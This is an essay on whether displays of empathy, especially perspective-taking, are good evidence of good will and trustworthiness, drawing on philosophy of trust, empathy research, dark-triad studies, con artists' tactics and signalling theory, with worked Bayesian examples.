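# Empathy as a signal of trustworthiness: does taking someone's perspective show good will?

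## Trust, good will, empathy and evidence

Empathy, in the everyday sense, is the ability to understand what someone else is going through and to feel something about it. People often treat signs of it as grounds for trust. A patient warms to the doctor who asks how the illness has changed life at home, and a client stays with the adviser who understands why she is nervous about money. In such cases, people notice that someone has tried to see things from their side, infer that this person means well, and often decide to rely on them. Philosophers have studied trust as a separate subject mostly since the 1980s, psychologists have studied empathy under several competing definitions, and economists measure trust with games played for money. The question now also applies to software. Nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to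 surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

### Trust and reliance

The trustor is the person who trusts, and the trustee is the person or thing she trusts. Trusting involves relying, but much reliance involves no trust. To rely on something is roughly to plan as if it will happen, and people can rely in this way on a chair holding their weight or on another person being greedy. The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them. Most philosophers since then have tested whether trust was present by asking whether betrayal was possible.

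Baier also described a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers may keep buying there because they expect the new security guards to scare off poisoners and the shopkeeper has profits to protect. They still rely on the shop, but they no longer assume that nobody around them wishes them harm. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, adds that circumstances can force people to rely on someone, whereas people trust willingly and show it by not taking precautions, such as locking up a diary that a partner might read.

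We usually trust people only with particular things. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, you might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Trust also depends on ability, since nobody sensibly trusts a kind but incompetent mechanic with the brakes. Trustworthiness can therefore be defined as being competent at a task and disposed to do it for the right kind of reason. Philosophers largely agree about competence, but they disagree about what the right kind of reason is, and some deny that the reason matters. This disagreement affects what we should hope to learn from a display of empathy.

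### What makes a trustee trustworthy

Baier ties trust to good will, which here means concern for the trustor's interests for the trustor's own sake. Her first approximation of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". When I trust you, I leave you able to hurt me, confident that you won't. Karen Jones's 1996 definition, which Cogley quotes and then amends in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, keeps good will and adds that the trustor is optimistic about the trustee's competence and expects the trustee to be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on her. If Baier or the early Jones is right, a display of empathy signals trustworthiness only if it reveals concern for the trustor. Showing understanding is not enough, because a person can understand you perfectly and still wish you ill or be indifferent.

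The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects objections that good will is unnecessary or insufficient. We seem to trust strangers without presuming that they feel anything for us. Baier herself described a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it, which shows good will without trustworthiness. Cogley argues that counting on someone's good will is not enough for trust, because the trustor must also believe that the trustee owes her good will. A swindler like Bernie Madoff can count on his victims' good will when he tells them he needs their money to complete a deal, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed if they declined.

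Jones later gave up the good-will account. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of her 2012 article, argues that friendly feeling is too narrow a requirement, while a notion of good will broad enough to include honesty, conscientiousness and integrity is a catch-all for any positive motive. Jones instead considers someone trustworthy for a given person in a given domain if she is competent there and would treat the fact that this person is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Other considerations can outweigh such a reason, but not easily. Affection may lead a friend to give your dependence that weight, and conscientiousness may lead a doctor to do the same. Fear cannot, because a frightened person tracks your expectations only as long as you can punish her. Jones allows that a trustworthy person shows a measure of good will, but she holds that it consists in this responsiveness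 to being counted on, not in a further motive behind it.

On this later view, a display of empathy has to show that the trustee has noticed the trustor's dependence and gives it weight. Empathy helps somewhat with noticing. A trustee has to recognise that someone is counting on her, and for what, and Jones remarks that this takes attunement to others. People who see dependence where there is none become meddlesome, and people who miss it let others down. But Jones holds that the people we can count on should show that they give our dependence weight by actually doing something that anticipates how we would want to count on them.

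In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, the political theorist Russell Hardin (2002) bases trust on the trustee's self-interest. You want our relationship to continue, so you have your own reasons to take my interests into account, or, in Hardin's term, to "encapsulate" them in yours. On this account, a display of empathy is evidence of trustworthiness only if it shows that the trustee wants the relationship to last. A shopkeeper's attentiveness to a regular customer could show this even if the motive were wholly commercial. Jones objects with a case that Hardin himself took from *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer make money together out of army funds until the officer's posting ends. Trifonov then keeps what he has borrowed and denies that there was ever an arrangement. Jones takes this to show that the officer's expectations had only ever mattered to Trifonov as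 a marker for his own gain. Hardin can fairly reply that the officer had good grounds for trust while the relationship lasted and none afterwards, but his account then has little to offer where two people will deal with each other only once.

Katherine Hawley leaves motive out of her account of trust and trustworthiness. On her view, I trust you to do something when I think you are committed to doing it and I rely on you to follow through. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat what is left, I rely on her without trusting her. Once we start planning our lunches together, I may have grounds to feel betrayed if she brings nothing. In *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley (2019) defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which people can fail to do however well they mean. Her earlier essay *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (Hawley, 2015) describes the "terribly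 nice" person who cannot refuse a request, takes on too much and misses the deadline.

If Hawley is right, a display of empathy is useful only so far as it helps predict whether someone will keep her commitments. It could even count against a trustee whose sympathy leads her to promise too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficult case for Hawley's account, taken from the philosopher Andrew Kirton. An enlisted sailor struggling in the water trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers saved the officers first, even though they had kept their commitment.

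Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but much of the argument about empathy does not depend on the outcome. Only Baier and the early Jones treat good will itself as what to look for. For the later Jones, good will is one of several states that can make a person responsive, so evidence of it is useful but not required. For Hardin and Hawley, it is at most a rough guide to something else. Showing that empathy reveals good will is therefore not enough to show that it reveals trustworthiness, and a trustee who lacks good will may still do what she is trusted to do.

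### What the word "empathy" covers

"Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology found that ordinary people also disagree about what "empathy" means. In a paper in press on a common vocabulary, Davis and his co-authors propose keeping "empathy" as an umbrella term and using narrower terms for research claims. Three of their components matter most here.

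A scene from the psychologist Daniel Batson's *These Things Called Empathy* helps to distinguish perspective-taking, shared feeling and empathic concern. You meet a friend for lunch. She is distracted, then begins to cry and explains that she is losing her job. She says she is hurt and a bit scared. Perspective-taking is trying to work out what she thinks, feels or wants, either by imagining how you would feel in her place (self-oriented) or by imagining how she, with her own history and values, experiences it (other-oriented). You may get it wrong, for example by concluding that she is angry when she is not. Shared feeling, which Davis and co-authors call "vicarious affect", occurs when her distress sets off a similar feeling in you. Empathic concern, also called "sympathy" or "compassion", is feeling sorry for her with a focus on her welfare, and it usually brings some wish to help.

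Another reaction in Batson's scene is easy to mistake for concern. There has been talk of job cuts at your workplace too, and seeing your friend makes you anxious and uneasy. Psychologists call this personal distress. The discomfort is your own, and you could relieve it by changing the subject or looking away, which wouldn't help her.

A person can have one of these states without the others. One colleague could describe the friend's fears exactly and feel nothing. Another might be close to tears, mostly because he is worried about his own mortgage. A third might care a great deal but misread her completely, pressing her to fight a dismissal that she has already accepted. Calling all three "empathic" invites a bad argument: she understood me, so she is empathic; empathic people care about others; so she cares about me. The word means perspective-taking in the first step and empathic concern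 in the second, and nothing in the argument connects them. Davis and co-authors use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. The opposite mistake, the "jangle fallacy", is to assume that one thing is two because it has two names. Both can mislead a reader of research as well as a trustor. If a study found that people high in empathic concern keep their promises, that would be no reason to expect the same of people who are good at guessing what others think.

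An observer has to infer all three, because she sees or hears only expressed empathy, meaning words or gestures that convey understanding or concern, whatever the person actually thinks or feels.

### How to weigh a sign

Hardin describes a rational trustor as someone who makes a rough estimate of how likely the trustee is to prove trustworthy and then corrects it as new evidence comes in. Probability theory has an exact rule for the correction. Let H be a hypothesis and E a sign that might bear on it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is then

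P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

or, in words, the odds on the hypothesis after seeing the sign equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose it rains on one day in five, so the odds of rain are 1 to 4. Dark clouds appear in the morning on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so a dark morning raises the odds of rain from 1 to 4 to even, a 50 per cent chance. A clear morning is also evidence, with a ratio of 20/80, and lowers the odds to 1 to 16, or a chance of about 6 per cent. If dark clouds also appeared on 80 per cent of dry days, the ratio would be 1, and seeing them would not change the odds of rain, even though they regularly came before it.

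The strength of a display of empathy as evidence of good will depends as much on how often people without good will show empathy as on how often kind people do. It also depends on what the display is supposed to be evidence of. An accurate remark about what you are afraid of may be strong evidence that the speaker has understood you, weaker evidence that she tried to, and weaker still that she cares.

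Some philosophers doubt that trust should follow evidence in this way. People who trust a friend tend to resist evidence against her, and parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to abuse their trust, hoping he will become trustworthy. Bayes' rule applies to the parents' belief about how the teenager will behave, but it does not settle whether they are right to lend him the car. A display of empathy might support a belief about how someone will behave.

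Empathy and good will raise three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether trustors treat a display of empathy as a sign of good will, which an experimenter can study without knowing anything about the trustee's motives. The second is whether the display really is such a sign, which depends on whether trustees with good will produce it more often than those without. Answering this requires a measure of good will that is independent of the display. The third is how strong a sign it is, as measured by the likelihood ratio. There is no reason to expect the same ratio in every setting. It will depend largely on whether the display is a costly signal, meaning one that is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it signals. The same sympathetic sentence might have a high ratio from an old friend with nothing to gain, but a ratio close to 1 from a stranger with something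 to sell.

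## A friend's advice: the argument that perspective-taking shows good will

Suppose you ask a friend whether to take a new job, and she answers with platitudes or tells you what she did at your age. Her advice might be sound in general, but she shows no sign of having thought about the choice from your side, with your values and history. In *Can the Relationship Between Empathy and Trust Explain Our Distrust in AI?*, the philosopher Will Kidder (2022) uses a case like this to argue that we look for empathy when we decide whom to trust. He writes that a friend who engages with your experiences and values gives you evidence that her advice will be "considerate of your values and goals".

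Kidder takes empathy to mean simulating another person's perspective in imagination, and he gives it two roles. First, the trustor can use it to find out what moves the trustee. Kidder imagines someone deciding whether to lend money. She will probably be more reluctant if picturing the borrower's attitude towards her leaves her cold than if she can imagine him feeling respect and good will. Second, the trustee can empathise, and the trustor can count that effort as evidence, as in the case of the friend's advice.

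The lender can imagine the borrower's good will whether or not he has any, and Kidder's comparison shows when she would be inclined to trust him, not when she would be right to. Spaulding, in *Trust and Empathy*, gives a better reason for trying to understand a trustee's motives. Some philosophers hold that when other people's lives are too unlike our own to imagine, we should trust them. Spaulding replies that if you don't understand someone's motives and competence, it would border on irrational to leave your children with them on the grounds that you are in no position to judge. So the lender needs some idea of why the borrower would repay. But she can also get it by asking him or his previous lenders, and Kidder accepts that empathy is only one way of finding out.

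The argument about the friend has more steps than Kidder's short statement of it suggests:

1. Advice on a personal decision is worth trusting only if the adviser is able to advise you well and wants to do so for the right kind of reason.
2. Advising you well means finding what suits your values, history and goals, which may differ from hers.
3. An adviser who makes the effort to imagine the decision from your perspective is more likely to find it than one who doesn't.
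4. An adviser who makes that effort is also more likely to care how things turn out for you.
5. Your friend's reply shows that she has made the effort.
6. So her reply is evidence that she is able to advise you and that she means well.

Kidder argues for steps 2 and 3 directly. Step 4 is at most implicit in his remark that we want to know whether trustees are "able and willing" to imagine things from our perspective. Willingness depends on motive, but people can be willing for reasons other than good will. Without step 4, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that your friend is able to advise you.

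### Imagining yourself and imagining someone else

Kidder wants the friend's perspective-taking to be other-oriented rather than self-oriented. He takes this distinction from the philosopher Amy Coplan's *Will the Real Empathy Please Stand Up?* (2011). Coplan objected to researchers using one word for everything from mimicry to deliberate thought about another mind. She reserves "empathy" for a process that meets three conditions: affective matching, other-oriented perspective-taking and self-other differentiation. Kidder defends her definition and explains each condition in *The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry* (2021).

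Affective matching means coming to feel, to some degree, the way another person feels. Kidder describes sitting on the subway next to a woman who is silently fuming about a hit-and-run accident she saw that day. He might catch her tension from her scowl and crossed arms without knowing what it was about. He would then share her unpleasant, agitated state, but not her moral outrage. Psychologists call this emotional contagion.

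To share the outrage, he would have to know what it was about, which calls for other-oriented perspective-taking. Coplan calls the self-oriented kind "pseudo-empathy". To imagine the accident as the woman saw it, he would have to keep his own knowledge and preferences out of it, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls "quarantine". Kidder treats success at this as a matter of degree and points out that only the relevant parts of a perspective matter. A friend who wants to understand how you feel about climate change, for example, does not need to take on your feelings about capital punishment.

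Self-other differentiation means that the empathiser stays aware, throughout, that the thoughts and feelings she is imagining belong to someone else.

Someone could meet all three of these conditions without caring what happens to you. Kidder himself uses "sympathy" for concern about others and says that it need not involve sharing their perspective. If empathy in Coplan's sense does go together with good will, that is a fact about people rather than part of its definition, so we need evidence for it.

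Reiljan (2016), in *From Defining Empathy to Mapping Empathy*, argues that Coplan sets the standard for successful empathy too high and that there are good reasons to drop affective matching. The advice case supports Reiljan on matching, because if you are panicking about a decision, you may be better off with a friend who understands the panic and stays calm. Peter Goldie argued that nobody can imagine being another person, and that the most we can do is imagine ourselves in that person's situation. Even if he is right, a friend who imagines herself in your situation can pay more or less attention to how you differ from her, and Kidder's argument depends only on that difference in attention.

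### Two replies from the same friend

You have taught history for twelve years, and a school in another city has offered you a post as deputy head. You write to a friend who has known you all that time. She might reply:

> Take it! I nearly turned down the Leeds job, and I'd be climbing the walls by now if I had. I could never teach the same lessons every year. If it were me I'd have packed already.

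Or she might reply:

> The year you ran the department, you rang me every Sunday night dreading Monday because of the meetings, not the teaching. This job sounds like a lot of meetings too. But I know you've been worried about money since the roof went. Do you want the job, or the salary? And what happens with your mum if you move?

The Leeds reply is self-oriented. You learn mostly about your friend, who gets bored easily and is glad she moved. You can also tell that she is excited for you, but not whether she has noticed that you like teaching the same lessons every year. Her advice may still be good. In a passage Reiljan quotes, Coplan allows that self-oriented perspective-taking gives some understanding when two people are very alike or when nearly everyone would respond to the situation in the same way. If you are as restless as your friend, her experience in Leeds is a decent guide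 to yours.

Your friend is thinking about you in her reply about the Sunday calls. She separates the meetings from the teaching, keeps her own taste for change out of it, and asks about what she doesn't know. Her reply draws on years of listening to you. But you still can't tell what she wants to happen. If you move, she loses a friend who lives nearby, and two of the three things she raises are reasons to stay. Everything she says could be accurate and well chosen, and she could still be saying it because she wants you to stay.

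She may not have imagined anything, either. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, describes the "Cherry Pie Problem". If you love cherry pie and I loathe it, you should not plan my party by asking what dessert you would want in my place. You could correct for this by imagining yourself with my tastes, but Schwitzgebel notes that it is simpler to give me the dessert you know I prefer. Likewise, a friend who remembers that you hate meetings can say so without imagining herself in your place. Skipping that step hardly affects her ability to advise you, but it matters more if the effort of imagining is supposed to show that she cares.

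### From perspective-taking to concern to helping

One way to defend the step from effort to caring is to show that imagining another person's feelings makes people care. Daniel Batson has argued for much of his career that imagining how a person in need feels produces empathic concern, which leads to a motive to help her. His empathy-altruism hypothesis, presented in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), is that the motive produced by this concern is altruistic, meaning that its ultimate goal is the other person's welfare and not some benefit for the helper. Such a motive is close to good will in Baier's sense.

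Personal distress can also lead people to help, since helping is one way to end their own discomfort. But when leaving is easy, a distressed listener can end the discomfort that way instead, while a listener who is concerned for the other person still has a reason to help.

*Perspective Taking* (Batson, Early and Salvarani, 1997) tested whether imagining how another person feels and imagining oneself in that person's place produce different mixtures of concern and distress. Undergraduates listened to what they believed was a pilot radio interview with a young woman in serious need. The experimenters asked some of them to imagine how she felt about what had happened and how it had affected her life, others to imagine how they themselves would feel in her situation, and a comparison group to stay objective and detached. The students then rated their own emotions. Both groups that had been asked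 to imagine reported concern, but those who imagined themselves in her place also reported personal distress.

So the two imagining groups differed in distress, and there is no sign in the data that self-oriented imagining produced less concern. In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues (2020) converted the study's results for concern into standardised differences, which express the gap between two groups' averages as a fraction of the typical spread of scores. Students who imagined the woman's feelings scored 0.55 higher on concern than the objective group, and those who imagined themselves in her place scored 0.84 higher. With only 20 students in each group, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.6 either way. The gap between the two imagining groups could therefore easily be chance, and even the 0.55 is just about compatible with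 no effect.

McAuliffe and colleagues then pooled 177 such comparisons from 85 papers. Across 19 comparisons of the two ways of imagining, concern was 0.12 higher when people imagined the other person's feelings. This small difference mostly shrank further when the researchers corrected for unpublished results. More surprisingly, imagining the other's feelings raised concern by only 0.08 compared with listening without special instructions, which was not statistically significant. Trying to stay objective lowered it by 0.45. Most people seem to feel concern for someone in trouble without being instructed to imagine their feelings. Trying to stay objective can suppress that concern, but trying harder to imagine the person's feelings adds little.

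If the same holds for friends, a visible effort to see your side is weak evidence of extra concern, because a friend who simply listened might feel just as much. A friend who stays detached from your problem gives you better evidence that they feel less concern. But the listeners in these experiments rated their own feelings, and they mostly heard about strangers in distress, whereas a teacher with a job offer isn't suffering. The experimenters also decided who would do the imagining, so the results show what perspective-taking does to people but not who chooses to do it. People who already care about you may be the ones who make the effort, in which case it would be a good sign of caring even if it never made anyone care more.

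Psychologists also disagree about why people who feel more empathic concern tend to help more. Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1997), in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?*, argue that empathy leads at best to superficial helping. They attribute more demanding help to self-other overlap, a sense that the other person is partly oneself, which would mean that such help is not really altruistic. Even if they are right, empathy could produce a thoughtful message about a job offer, because writing one takes little effort. But you might be relying on your friend for something harder, such as telling you to go when she would rather you stayed.

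A passing feeling of concern is not a settled disposition either. Schwitzgebel retells an ancient Chinese story about King Xuan of Qi, who saw an ox on its way to sacrifice, could not bear its frightened look, and had his servants take a sheep instead. When the same king invaded the state of Yan, its people welcomed him with food, and he killed them and plundered their goods. The philosopher Mengzi, who advised the king, thought that such compassion was only the "sprout" of benevolence, and that people had to cultivate it.

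### What the attentive reply is evidence of

The reply about the Sunday calls is strong evidence that your friend pays attention to you, because she could hardly have written it without listening to you for years. It is also good evidence that she is fit to advise you, at least about what you will enjoy. But if she knows nothing about what deputy heads do all day, her understanding of you will be of limited help.

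It is evidence of good will only if people make this sort of effort mainly for those they care about. Suppose 60 per cent of friends who care about you would write the attentive reply, compared with 20 per cent of friends who don't, and the rest would write something like the Leeds reply. The likelihood ratio is then 60/20, or 3, for the attentive reply and 40/80, or one half, for the Leeds reply. If you were already 90 per cent sure that she cared, the attentive reply would raise that to about 96 per cent and the Leeds reply would lower it to about 82 per cent. Neither should change your mind much about an old friend. With an acquaintance, where you started at even odds, the attentive reply would raise the probability to 75 per cent and the Leeds reply would lower it to 33 per cent.

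These numbers are invented, and the 20 per cent is the most open to dispute. Many people study others closely without caring about them. A career coach may do it for a fee. A colleague may know what you dread because he wants your job when you leave, and Kidder grants that a con artist can use empathy to gather information and win trust. If 90 per cent of coaches who care about their clients give attentive advice, and 85 per cent of those who don't care also give it, the ratio is barely above 1, and a client who gets attentive advice learns almost nothing about whether her coach cares about her.

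Friendship is different because your friend wasn't paid to answer the phone on Sunday nights. She had little to gain by listening, and an indifferent person would probably have found reasons not to pick up. So the premise about effort is fairly plausible for old friends. But then most of the evidence of her good will is the years of phone calls, which you knew about before you asked for advice.

The attentive reply is stronger evidence of trustworthiness under Karen Jones's later account, in which a trustworthy person responds to being counted on. By asking whether you want the salary or the job, your friend shows that she understands what you are relying on her for, and she has adapted her answer to it.

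### Good will in a clumsy reply

The friend who wrote about Leeds may care about you just as much. She wants you to have what made her happy, and her mistake, if it is one, is like serving cherry pie to someone who loathes it. Setting aside one's own preferences is a skill, and some affectionate people are bad at it. Close friends may even be tempted not to try, because they assume they already know what you think. The experiments fit this explanation, since people who imagined themselves in another person's place felt about as much concern as people who imagined that person's feelings.

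There is still some reason to count a self-oriented reply for less. In Batson, Early and Salvarani's study, imagining oneself in the woman's situation also produced distress, which can look like concern from outside. Suppose your friend had written "Don't go, I was so lonely when I moved, I can't bear to think about it." She might be worried for you, or she might want relief from a bad memory, which she would get if you turned the job down. Schwitzgebel has a related moral worry. He sees something admirable in viewing others as like oneself, but finds it a little self-centred to make a habit of reaching concern for them by considering what one's own interests would be in their place.

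The effect of self-oriented imagining on behaviour seems to depend on the situation. In *As you would have them do unto you*, Batson, Lishner and colleagues (2003) let participants assign themselves and another person to two tasks, one clearly more desirable. Imagining themselves in the other's place did little to make participants choose more fairly. In a second experiment, participants began with an assignment that favoured them and could give it up for an equal split, and the same exercise made them more likely to do so.

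You can often learn more from what your friend does next. Suppose you tell her that you like teaching the same lessons and that it's the meetings you can't stand. If she cares, she will probably drop Leeds and start again from what you said, perhaps with some embarrassment. If she mainly wanted to talk about Leeds, she will probably keep talking about it. Once you've corrected her, she no longer has to guess what you want, so her response depends less on how perceptive she is.

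People can also show good will without taking anyone's perspective. In Mengzi's best-known example, someone suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well and feels alarm and compassion. As Schwitzgebel reads the passage, the onlooker does not need to imagine being the child or the child's parents. Likewise, a friend might show good will by offering to give up her Saturday to drive you to the new school and sit with your mother while you look round, even if she tells you she has no idea what you should do and says nothing about how the decision feels to you.

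### Perspective-taking at work

At work, people have more to gain from looking trustworthy, so the premise about effort is weaker. Michele Williams (2012), in *Building and Rebuilding Trust*, argues that taking colleagues' perspectives nonetheless makes people more trustworthy in several ways. It leads them to sympathise and so act benevolently. It brings their goals closer to their colleagues', so they forgo gains that would hurt people whose welfare they now value. It also helps them influence how colleagues feel, because someone who can tell what others find threatening can avoid it and keep conversations pleasant.

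The claims about benevolence and shared goals rest partly on Batson's work, and the later pooled results suggest that deliberately taking a colleague's perspective may add little to the sympathy people would feel anyway. On the emotional route, Williams argues that people use their feelings as information, so a colleague who leaves a meeting feeling understood may judge the other person more trustworthy. But that feeling depends on how skilfully the other person handled the meeting, and they could produce it without caring about the colleague at all.

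Williams also describes "proactive trustworthiness", which means doing something because you expect others to see it as trustworthy, even if it seems unnecessary to you. For example, a manager who has drawn up a fair holiday rota might realise that one member of staff will suspect favouritism, and explain to him how she decided. Perspective-taking can also help an offender recognise a breach of trust that only the injured person has noticed, so that she can apologise for it.

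The manager's visit isn't underhand, and it may spare her colleague a miserable week. But Williams points out that researchers have usually described trust as growing while one person watches another over time, and have paid little attention to how the person being watched often tries to influence the other's judgment. The colleague would hear the same explanation of the rota whether the manager gave it because she cares how he feels or because she wants no complaints before her own promotion comes up.

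## The con artist: perspective-taking without good will

The manager who explained her rota may have had mixed motives, but a swindler's motives are plain once you know what he is doing. He still has to do much of what the attentive friend did. He finds out what his victim hopes for and fears, keeps his own tastes out of the conversation, and fits his offer to her history. If he reads her badly, he makes no money. It is hard to tell whether a good friend is showing you skill at reading you or concern for you, because he has both, whereas the swindler has only the skill.

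### The trickster in the philosophy of trust

Baier writes that trust always invites con artists, and that criminals, "not moral philosophers, have been the experts" at telling its forms apart. Most people notice that they trusted someone in a particular way only after that trust has broken down, but a criminal has to notice it before then.

Philosophers mostly discuss the trickster as a counterexample to Baier's view that trusting people means relying on their good will. Richard Holton objected in 1994 that a trickster can "rely on your goodwill without trusting you" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, he asks a kind woman for money because she is kind. So trust must involve more than relying on good will.

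Holton suggested that we trust people when we rely on them from the "participant stance", the attitude we take towards people we hold responsible for what they do. Pamela Hieronymi developed this into the idea that a trustor thinks about the trustee's reasons for acting somewhat as she would think about her own. Cogley replies that a good trickster does this too. He imagines Bernie Madoff approaching an investor who likes to support other people's plans, has a soft spot for friends of her friends, is careful with money but occasionally takes risks, and finds his client list impressive. Madoff knows all this about her but, on Cogley's account, still doesn't trust her, because he doesn't believe she owes him good will.

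In Holton's puzzle, the trickster relies on the victim's good will. The victim, though, has to judge the trickster's good will, and she may treat his empathy as evidence of it. Madoff understands his victim correctly, including that she is kind. She sees that he understands her and concludes that he is kind too, but his understanding shows only that he is skilled at reading her.

Cogley also helps explain why this mistake is so harmful. He holds that friends owe each other good will, and that posing as a trusted friend was a large part of Madoff's success. An investor who mistakes his attentiveness for friendship thinks better of him, and she may also feel that she owes him good will in return and that checking his accounts would be an insult.

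### Tactical empathy

The anthropologists Nils Bubandt and Rane Willerslev use the term "tactical empathy" for taking another person's perspective to deceive. They drew on fieldwork about hunting in Siberia and political violence in Indonesia, and extended the idea to internet scammers and everyday seducers. They complained that scholars had almost entirely overlooked such cases because the scholars assumed empathy was a virtue.

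Throop and Zahavi agree in *Dark and Bright Empathy* that people can use empathy to deceive, but they deny that this idea is new. About a century earlier, the philosopher Max Scheler argued that someone can empathise with a person while being indifferent to his plight, and that cruelty requires empathy. A torturer who can detect small changes in a prisoner's face knows better how to hurt him. Even sharing a victim's feelings may not protect her. Breithaupt defines empathy in *The Bad Things We Do because of Empathy* as co-experiencing another person's situation, and he includes sadistic empathy among its harmful forms.

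Throop and Zahavi also object to grouping the scammer with the seducer. They reserve "empathy" for perceiving another person's experience directly, as when we see anger in someone's face. The seducer presumably sees the woman he is pursuing, while the scammer hardly ever sees his victim. Whatever we call the two cases, this difference affects what the victim can infer. If a seducer notices the woman hesitate and changes the subject, he has at least paid attention to her. A scammer may have sent the same message about loneliness to five hundred people, and software can now write such messages for almost nothing. The lonely recipients will feel understood, though he has not thought about any of them individually.

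A swindler who talks to his victim can improve as he goes. The website Farnam Street, summarising the writer Maria Konnikova's work on confidence artists, describes how they use what a victim has told them to get her to reveal more. People open up to someone who seems familiar or similar to them. If a widow mentions that she misses choir practice, the swindler can claim that he used to sing tenor. By the third conversation he knows enough about her life, nearly all of it learnt from her, to sound like an old friend.

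### Do manipulative people read others well?

Psychologists have studied something close to this through three personality traits called the "dark triad". Narcissism involves entitlement and a grand view of oneself, Machiavellianism involves cynicism and calculated deceit, and psychopathy involves callousness and impulsiveness. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants to examine how these traits correlate with two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy covers perspective-taking and understanding what others think and feel. Affective empathy means responding emotionally to what they feel. A correlation of 0 would mean that a trait and a kind of empathy had no linear relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which one fell as the other rose.

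| Trait | Correlation with cognitive empathy (95% interval) | Correlation with affective empathy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.07) |
| Machiavellianism | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.29 (−0.32 to −0.26) |
| Psychopathy | −0.23 (−0.35 to −0.11) | −0.35 (−0.43 to −0.27) |

Machiavellianism comes closest to the con artist's profile. If scores follow a bell curve, someone more Machiavellian than 98 per cent of people would on average score around the 43rd percentile for cognitive empathy and around the 28th for affective empathy. Such a person would understand others about as well as most people do but feel noticeably less for them. People with strong psychopathic traits report more trouble with both kinds of empathy.

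The result for psychopathy and cognitive empathy is shaky because the findings vary so much. One of the eleven studies found a correlation of −0.57, while the other ten average about −0.18. Shukla and Upadhyay estimate that a new study could find anything from −0.64 to 0.18. The direction is fairly consistent, though. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, a review that counted correlations instead of pooling them, lists 35 negative and only three positive ones for psychopathy, and 29 negative and seven positive for Machiavellianism. So there is little support here for the common idea that manipulators are unusually good at reading minds, at least on average.

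But all these figures come from self-report questionnaires. Shukla and Upadhyay cite earlier work suggesting that such answers reflect how motivated people are to empathise more than how well they can do it. A callous man who says he rarely sees things from other people's side may be right about his habits, yet do it very well when he could make money from it. Performance tests avoid this problem. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, Gillespie and Abu-Akel gave 92 healthy adults a film-based test of how well they understood what characters were thinking. Those who scored higher on meanness, the callous side of psychopathy, were less likely to read too much into what the characters did. This is one small sample, but the result does not suggest that callous people are bad at understanding what others think.

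The figures for affective empathy don't measure good will directly either. Depending on the questionnaire, "affective empathy" can include catching someone's mood, becoming distressed, and feeling concern. The participants in Shukla and Upadhyay's studies were also ordinary volunteers with more or less of each trait, not convicted fraudsters. The evidence on offenders is less clear. *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, a review of 66 studies of people assessed with the standard clinical checklist for psychopathy, questions the common assumption that psychopathic people lack empathy, but the studies reported their results too differently to be pooled.

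Swindlers who misread their victims tend to fail, so the ones a trustor meets will read people better than the average manipulator does. Shukla and Upadhyay also mention research that identified a group of "dark empaths", who combine dark traits with high empathy. Even a few such people would make an attentive manner risky evidence of good will where large sums are at stake. Competition can also bring out selfish perspective-taking in people without dark personalities.

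### Hidden traits, visible signs and mimics

Signalling theory is a general way to work out when to believe a sign. *Signals of Trustworthiness in Social Exchange* (Przepiorka, Gambetta and Berger, 2016) describes its basic situation, in which a sender tries to persuade a receiver of something the receiver cannot observe, often a quality of the sender. In their essay "Trust in Signs", the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta had already applied the theory to trust.

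The trustor wants to know whether the trustee has a trait that would make him trustworthy, such as good will. She can't see the trait, so she looks for a visible sign that tends to go with it. But trustees benefit from her trust whether or not they have the trait, so those who lack it have a reason to copy the sign. Bacharach and Gambetta call people who do this mimics. Because of them, the trustor has to decide whether to trust the sign as well as whether to trust the person.

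Whether she should depends on what the sign costs to produce and what the trustee gains from her trust. A sign separates honest people from mimics completely when

cost to the honest < gain to the honest, and cost to the mimic > gain to the mimic.

Honest people then find the sign worth producing and mimics don't. If some mimics also find it worth producing, the sign separates the two groups only partly. If all of them do, and they produce it as often as honest people, it doesn't separate the groups at all.

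Suppose a widow judges financial advisers by whether they will spend ten evenings hearing about her life before they discuss her savings. An adviser who likes her finds this mildly tiring and would put the cost at £200. An adviser who doesn't care about her is bored and resents every hour, so he would put it at £1,000. Either would earn £600 in fees, so only the adviser who likes her comes, and the evenings work as a costly signal of good will. A swindler is just as bored as the indifferent adviser, but he comes to all ten evenings because he plans to take £80,000.

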